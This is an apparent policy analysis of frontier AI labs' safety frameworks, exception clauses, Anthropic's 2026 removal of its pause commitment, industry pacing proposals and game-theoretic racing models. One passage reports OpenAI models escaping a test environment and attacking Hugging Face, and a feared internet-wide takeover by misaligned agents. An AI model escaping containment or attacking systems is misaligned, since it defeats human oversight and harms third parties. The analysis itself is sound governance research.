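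Meta's and Microsoft's 2025 frameworks made the comparison in other ways. Microsoft considered how much help a model gives beyond tools already available, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under that test, a rival's release can keep Meta's model below the threshold, so Meta would not need an exception. Outsiders would find this harder to notice than OpenAI using its clause, which requires the company to announce what it has done. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its commitments about competitors.

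### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called its older *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach, so the two apply together. The new framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the older one starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

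In biology and cybersecurity, its upper tiers of danger closely follow the older High and Critical definitions. It also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, but sets no distinct tiers for manipulation. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing before it. This approach also gives the company one less test result to wait for before release.

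The new framework has no marginal-risk clause. If the remaining risk exceeds a level that OpenAI itself decides is acceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it. For a model that both frameworks cover, OpenAI would therefore have to meet this condition even if it invoked the older framework's clause.

The biggest improvement is OpenAI's promise to document why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. NASA's 1983 O-ring waiver left out an assumption of this kind. A reviewer who knows the assumptions behind a decision can check later whether they still hold.

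OpenAI's rules for revisiting a decision are looser. Every six months, it decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models in Europe. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models frequently will often meet that last condition. When OpenAI updates a model, it may run what it calls lighter-touch evaluations to see whether it needs new safeguards or a new report.

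The final sections add very little to the list of people who can block a release. OpenAI refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves one. It assigns legal compliance to OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, and the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the document and present material ones to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", wording that does not require either body's approval.

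The older framework is simpler to change. The Safety Advisory Group reviews an amendment and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive then decides through the usual process. The chief executive can therefore accept the risk of one release or change the rule for all releases.

### Google's exemption for small releases

Google DeepMind's rules come closer to a formal exception. The company normally makes a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model, but a footnote lets it skip this for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers. The "appropriate governance function" must first find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a danger threshold. For the more serious thresholds, this finding may require a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe.

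This reasoning is cautious because Google has to assume that the untested model might be dangerous, and then ask whether a small release would still be safe. The weakness is that the exemption has no clear limit. "A small number of trusted testers" is only an example, with no maximum, and the footnote does not specify when the exemption ends. A preview for fifty laboratories could grow to five thousand customers through small additions that would each look minor, as each new piece of O-ring damage did.

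Google makes another full assessment of a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new abilities or much better performance, and Google also believes the change could undermine its original reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff examine versions of the model after each completed round of post-training, looking at their origin, size and scores on general tests, and may add short versions of the danger tests. This protects better against reclassification than OpenAI's footnote on derived models, because Google's staff have to look for an increase before concluding that there wasn't one.

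The public text is much less clear about who makes these decisions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new version's earlier warning levels and stronger security but says the governance section lacks detail. Google mentions responsibilities and escalation procedures without explaining who makes which decision, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. It may bring in outsiders "as needed". Google can therefore describe almost any internal sign-off as authorised, and outsiders have no published approval process to check it against.

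### Meta, Microsoft and xAI in 2025

METR's comparison also covers Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In December 2025, Microsoft required a written recommendation before its executive officers, or their delegates, approved a high-risk model. The recommendation had to argue that safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Meta barred the release of a model at its High risk level until safeguards had reduced the risk to Moderate, and required development to stop at Critical. A leadership team at Meta decided whether to release a model.

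xAI relied more on numbers. In its August 2025 framework, a model could answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

These terms may change. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions of the company's rules between May 2024 and April 2026, and the GovAI commentary notes that the latest is the only one published without a press release.

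### The rules against the eight controls

The table scores the OpenAI and Google documents on the eight exception controls. "Yes" means the text provides the control for decisions to release with less review or weaker safeguards. "Partly" means the control is optional, vague or limited to some of those decisions. The scores cover only the written rules, not how the companies behave.

| Control | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* |
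|---|---|---|---|
| Named authoriser | Yes: chief executive or designee | Yes: refers to the older framework | Partly: an unspecified "governance function" |
| Written reasons | Partly: records the advisory group's reasons, but not always the chief executive's | Yes: justification, with conditions that could undo it | Partly: safety case at the more serious thresholds |
| Limited scope | Partly: a marginal-risk change covers a whole area of capability | Partly: a justification covers one model | Partly: small releases, with no maximum size |
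| Expiry date | No | Partly: six-monthly decision on updating reports, with exemptions | No |
| Substitute safeguards | Partly: must remain stronger than the rival's | Partly: more safeguards if the risk is too high | Partly: restricted access |
| Independent reviewer | Partly: board can reverse; outside opinions optional | Partly: board oversight; outside opinions optional | No: outsiders "as needed" |
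| Disclosure | Partly: must announce marginal-risk changes; may redact results | Partly: model reports and a public log of framework changes | Partly: no regular risk reports |
| Later review | Partly: if safeguards appear to fail | Partly: after incidents or material changes | Partly: monitoring and checks on new versions |

OpenAI's two documents cover more together than either does alone, because one names the decision-maker and the other requires a proper justification. The weakest row in the table is the one on expiry dates. Companies replace AI models much faster than NASA replaced shuttle parts, so an exception for one model often ends when that model is replaced. A reduced standard for a whole area of capability is more worrying, because it applies to every later model until someone raises it again.

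OpenAI also doesn't promise to keep a central register of exceptions like the one the White House memorandum requires of federal agencies. Without one, even the board might struggle to see that the company had made ten small exceptions in a year.

### How much to leave to judgement

One argument for discretion is that test scores only approximate danger, so they are not enough to settle the decision on their own. Judgement can also make the result stricter. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because the company could not rule it out. A rule that triggered safeguards only at a particular score would have allowed those models to be released with fewer of them.

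Fixed rules can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's first framework judged safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, which OpenAI now calls flawed. A model that refuses every test question gets a low score and so looks safe, even if a determined user could persuade it to answer. xAI's limit on dishonesty was easy to enforce, but a model could be dishonest in 49 per cent of the test cases and still pass. Companies that had to obey such limits without exception would also have a reason to choose ones that are easy to meet.

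Critics answer that a rule that leaves a company enough discretion is no longer a commitment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, makes this complaint about version 2. It finds OpenAI's thinking clearer than before, but objects that the safeguard sections generally don't say how confident the company must be that a protection works, so OpenAI can declare almost any level of protection sufficient.

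Google's alert thresholds, which are warning levels set below its main danger thresholds, show how discretion could go wrong gradually. When a model reaches one, Google investigates, and if it concludes that the model is still far from real danger, it may move the warning level. Sometimes that will be correct, because a test has become too easy to reveal much. But NASA did the same with O-ring erosion, and each investigation ended with a wider limit. Moving a level would be easier to justify if Google recorded a prediction each time and had somebody outside the project check it against the next model.

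The more serious objection is that the person with discretion over a release also has a stake in it. OpenAI's chief executive accepts the risk of a release, provides the resources for its safeguards, appoints the people who advise on it and answers to investors for its revenue. An adviser who objects too often may not be reappointed after their one-year term. These pressures can bias a decision even when people act in good faith. The managers at Marshall were mostly sincere, but the pressure to launch still affected how they judged the evidence.

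While tests are immature, it makes sense to let somebody use judgement, but that is no reason to give the decision to the person responsible for sales. The US Navy's submarine programme also allows exceptions, but the manager who wants one does not make the final decision. An AI company could do something similar without giving its safety group a permanent veto. If the group objected to a release, the company could delay the launch for seven days while the board decided whether to intervene. The board could then stop a release before it happened, instead of only reversing the decision afterwards, and the time limit would prevent indefinite delay.

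In training, OpenAI already places the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Under the monitoring rules it described in August 2026, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. For releases, by contrast, the chief executive can go ahead while the Safety Advisory Group is still asking for more tests.

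## Anthropic's 2026 policy change and the argument over holding back alone

Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the one before, and set out how capable a model had to become before the next level applied. Its central promise was that if Anthropic could not have those safeguards ready in time, it would pause development and release until they were. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped this promise, arguing that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the world less safe.

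Anthropic made this rule change openly and published its reasons. It said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals went ahead.

### A pause with an exception

Anthropic had called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if even an ordinary competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds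 without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the risk.

This exception was in a footnote. Many readers thought the pause commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Anthropic had relaxed smaller requirements before. In 2024, its own compliance review found that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one risked rushed and lower-quality tests. In May 2025, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its third-level security standard, the same month it first applied that level's safeguards. It reasoned that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a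 model hardly changed the risk. Both explanations are plausible, but each time Anthropic relaxed a requirement that it had just missed or was about to face.

### What Anthropic promises to do alone

For each danger threshold, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to do alone.

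The gap between what Anthropic commits to do alone and what it recommends for all developers widens as models become more dangerous. For a model that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping at least its existing protections, such as classifiers and access controls, which it expects will also meet the industry standard. For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own commitments for such a model are to research stronger security, keep full logs of its critical AI development, run alignment tests and publish reports. It could meet all of these commitments and still release a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

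Williams and Freund describe this as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The company did not lower any protection already in place.

Anthropic dropped a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under the old policy, it had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of harmful aims in any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this line, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had already published a report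 on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, so the public got much of the relevant analysis. But the company no longer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level when a model crosses the old threshold.

### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic's main substitute for the pause is a public risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and its most dangerous internal ones. Anthropic must state the risk that remains after safeguards, explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and disclose noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report. Having to disclose these departures and defend its reasoning again within six months has some of the effect of an expiry date.

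The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If a comparison with other companies' models plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission, must also approve the report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected the decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. This procedure provides stronger independent review than OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, which requires a public announcement but leaves the decision to the chief executive. Its weakness is that Anthropic itself judges whether the comparison was important enough to trigger the procedure.

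Outside review is much narrower and is automatic only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The reviewer receives an almost complete copy within a week of the board receiving its own and has 30 days to publish comments, so Anthropic can act before the comments arrive. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running trials of the process. Since April, the trust has also been able to require a public or private review of any risk report.

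Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with every launch, but when it releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the risks are significantly greater than those it has already analysed. Staff could therefore use such a model for a month or more before outsiders read about it.

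### Nine versions in three years

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its changelog and Anthropic's update page record how the policy reached this point.

| Version | Change that matters most for release decisions |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if the next level's safeguards are not ready; exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals without equivalent safeguards; longer interval between full tests |
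| 2.1, March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Third-level security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment; separate company plans and industry recommendations; risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
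| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | New definition of automated research; public notice of redactions; fewer staff see complete reports |

The revisions since February have given the trust real power over outside review but loosened some checks inside the company. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each risk report, whereas version 3.4 commits Anthropic only to asking for internal feedback. Anthropic used to share complete reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions.

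The definition of "highly capable" matters more than either change, because automatic outside review and Anthropic's strongest commitments about competitors both depend on it. Since July, a model has met the definition if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of automation and with further acceleration likely. If automation doubled the pace of research while other causes halved it, the overall pace would stay the same and the model would not meet the second test.

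### Commitments that depend on competitors

In an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", Anthropic describes three scenarios. Their wording has not changed since February.

Anthropic commits to delaying development and release if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends earlier if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

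If Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.

The third commitment covers individual safeguards on any model. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

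These commitments do not cover the situation in which competition is hardest. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model a month before a rival whose safeguards are weak or secret. Anthropic has no clear lead and no strong evidence that everyone else is being careful, so neither promise to delay applies. The second promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless or secretive.

Since April, the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover, and version 3.4 adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so. But any company is free to pause, and outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to a delay it has only promised to consider.

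### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's reasoning runs as follows:

1. The total risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research and influence how AI develops.
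4. A pause by one careful company could therefore make the world less safe.
5. A company should promise only what it can achieve regardless of its rivals, and make stronger measures depend on what they do.

Anthropic also had practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not show that the danger was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that it was high either. This "zone of ambiguity" made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Some of the strongest safeguards were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

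The conclusion depends on three premises: that rivals would carry on if Anthropic stopped, that being near the front gives it useful influence, and that its own models add little to the total risk.

### Would rivals carry on?

Other AI companies have followed Anthropic's example when doing so required fairly little sacrifice. Within months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later introduced comparable classifiers against biological misuse. A long pause would require far more sacrifice, and no frontier company has tested whether the others would join one.

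The most relevant evidence, from the summer of 2026, doesn't fully support either side. OpenAI paused some work after finding that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic had maintained in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI was therefore willing to slow down, at least partly, without a guarantee that others would follow. Anthropic's argument gives little reason to expect this. But Anthropic did not immediately pause too, which supports its prediction about how competitors behave.

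A company can also have selfish reasons to stop. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. The premise of the argument against holding back alone is probably right about a long, open-ended halt but too pessimistic about shorter ones.

### Does staying near the front give a company influence?

Anthropic has some evidence that being a leading developer gives it influence over how AI is regulated. It credits its policy with helping to shape laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. But this influence came largely from public commitments that others could copy, so it is weak support for abandoning one. Anthropic also conceded in February that safety had won little support from the federal government, even though the company was by then a leading developer.

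The same influence could now weaken safety policies at other companies. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will cite Anthropic's decision to justify weakening their own frameworks without adding anything like its risk reports.

The influence a company would lose by pausing depends on how long it pauses. A company three months ahead could stop for six weeks and still be in front. Anthropic accepts this logic in its appendix, where it promises to delay while it has a significant lead, but only for highly capable models.

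Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive began calling for a slowdown. Anthropic's investors benefit from the belief that the world needs the company at the front. The belief may still be true, but their interest in it is a good reason to want someone outside the company to check it.

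### How small is the added risk?

Like Google's similar argument about safeguards, this premise is stronger for misuse than for models that might cause harm on their own. It also conflicts with the claim about influence. The further ahead Anthropic is, the more likely it is to cross a new threshold first, when no rival has an equally dangerous model and Anthropic's release adds most of the risk. A new frontier model can also push competitors to hurry, which a comparison of existing models leaves out.

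The risks from different companies also add up. Suppose five companies each run a model with an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Together they create an annual risk of about 4.9 per cent. Each can correctly argue that stopping alone would make little difference, because a risk of about 3.9 per cent would remain. If all five accept this argument, none of them stops and the full risk remains.

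### What critics say, and how Anthropic answers

The critics' best argument is that a company needs a commitment to pause only when pausing is hard, such as when a rival is about to launch and investors are impatient. A promise that lapses in those conditions gives the public no assurance when it needs it. Every other company can also use Anthropic's reasoning. If each waits for the rest to hold back, all of them will move at the pace of the least careful developer, which is the result Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

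Williams and Freund add that breaking the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and that a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved others to act. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending the release would have either effect. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they compare to grading its own homework.

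Anthropic replies that the old commitments had begun to distort its behaviour. It could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In their view, the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, because using the exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but they came to see the risk reports as substantial compensation.

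That temptation remains under the new policy, because Anthropic can still justify a release by comparing itself with rivals. But it must now make that comparison in a document that its board and trust have to approve, which is better than making it in a footnote.

A fourth option was for Anthropic to promise a pause of fixed length, such as 60 days, while it asked competitors to match it. It would have known in advance how much it stood to lose, and a company near the front could have absorbed the loss without dropping out of the race. Williams and Freund suggest other manageable commitments, including minimum spending on safety goals and board approval for models above a set capability. Anthropic's argument justifies dropping the promise of an unlimited pause, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't replace it with a limited one.

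Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since campaigned more. In June 2026 it released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and Amodei wrote that the company intended to back it with substantial funding.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

An agreement between developers is the obvious remedy if the trouble with a pause is that others might not join it. Alaga and Schuett, researchers at GovAI, had already proposed one in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and if a model failed, its developer and then its competitors would pause related work.

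On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a much less specific statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but, as The Decoder noted, they did not ask for a pause.

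The letter commits its signatories to nothing and sets no condition for slowing down. But it shows that the belief behind Anthropic's policy change is common across the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to write the text.

### Amodei's two essays

Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally badly aligned group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

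He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Outside evaluation makes the other two steps more practical, because a company that can see whether its rivals are keeping an agreement has less reason to cheat first.

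Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on 30 November, proposing principles for legislation and announcing a waiting period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the terms. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The trigger is simple because it doesn't depend on a danger test or on what rivals do. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so the company could easily end it.

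Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra time Amodei asked for in September. Amodei's legal proposal therefore roughly fits his own argument, but Anthropic's voluntary version falls far short of it.

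### OpenAI's shared limits

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common rules for the industry. OpenAI wants "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and called on every frontier lab to make the same commitment, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

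The slowdown would begin when a developer reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. But OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass (ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the current text, but it would no longer be fair if the plan included an agreed numerical threshold.

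OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which it would use alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N). Lower is better, and a score of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that a model's perplexity score depends on how it divides text into pieces. Suppose two models assign a passage the same probability, with a natural logarithm of −600. One divides the passage into 200 pieces and scores about 20, while the other uses 250 and scores about 11. Developers could fix this by averaging over characters in an agreed text. O'Shei's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that skill at predicting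 text does not show what an agent will do with access to real systems. Perplexity might therefore help to decide when a model needs a closer look, but not whether it passes.

### What an agreement would need

| Proposal | Present commitment | What would trigger a slowdown | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | None | None specified | Nobody yet |
| Amodei, September | Anthropic will admit outside evaluators | Limits that companies and governments have yet to agree | Embedded evaluators |
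| Amodei, November | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Completion of the model's training | Embedded evaluators could |
| OpenAI, November | A statement of principle | A capability threshold, not yet set | Not yet specified |

Competitors that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which restricts deals to limit competition. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. State legislators from New York, Illinois and California want the companies to start sooner. In a letter released by the California Senate, they called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate and independent third parties would verify.

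By the end of November, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly asked for shared limits, which made it harder for either to assume the other would refuse. Neither had published the obvious next offer, to wait a fixed period, such as 60 days, once named competitors accepted the same wait and the same inspectors. Anthropic's appendix already contains a similar conditional promise. It requires strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards, which evaluators working inside all the companies could provide.

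## What formal models say about racing and safety effort

Anthropic's case against pausing unilaterally depends on a prediction about how rivals would respond. Economists and game theorists study such predictions with formal models that specify what each developer wants, knows and can choose. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

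### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of being first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

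A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε:

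- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s·e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains ε·s·e/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the team loses ε/n.

The equilibrium is s = µ/(e·n), where the gain and the loss are equal. If µ/(e·n) is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams and e = µ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

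If each of the two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's, in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team wins, with an average capability of 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk rises to 67 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can set its safety equal to its lead without falling behind. The lead also averages 1/3, so the risk is again 67 per cent.

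The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these risks of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability range doubled to µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

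A stronger dislike of losing always makes the race more dangerous. So does a smaller gap in capability between teams, because cutting corners on safety then gains a team more ground. Knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to stay in the race, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has little room for caution.

Extra teams usually add danger too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

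The model fits a single race for a decisive prize better than it fits a product launch. A company that releases its AI system three weeks after a rival can still sell it, which suggests that e is well below 1. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once and cannot react to the others.

### Do more companies make a race more dangerous?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a paper from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its money and computing power between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

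In the model, when the same total industry resources are divided among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. AGI arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, a firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good, but races anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms race in this case because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. With few firms, the extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry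 with many firms but increase it in one with few.

Holding the total fixed helps isolate the effect of fragmentation, but it limits how well the result applies to real entrants. A new AI company usually brings its own investors and chips, which changes the total as well as the number of firms.

Polborn, one of the three authors, had reached the opposite result about the number of players a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, each of N players chooses x, how loosely to restrict its technology. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest choice. A player wins the prize with probability x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α, where α measures how decisive a technical advantage is.

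Starting from equal choices, a player that loosens its restrictions by 1 per cent raises its chance of winning by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, which is 0.25α against one rival and 0.16α against four. But it bears the extra danger in full however many rivals it has. As long as the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, each rival beyond the first therefore makes loosening restrictions less attractive. The worst number of players is two, and a single developer would be safer than any larger field.

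Both results depend on their assumptions, so neither settles whether governments should want fewer AI companies. Polborn's earlier model also gives a reason to worry about new entrants, because the player who values winning most sets the level of recklessness that everyone adopts, and a newcomer could be that player.

### Putting numbers on the pressure

The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is closer to a forecast. Three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety work and research on more capable models. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on research spending, chosen to maximise their joint payoff,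 they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent.

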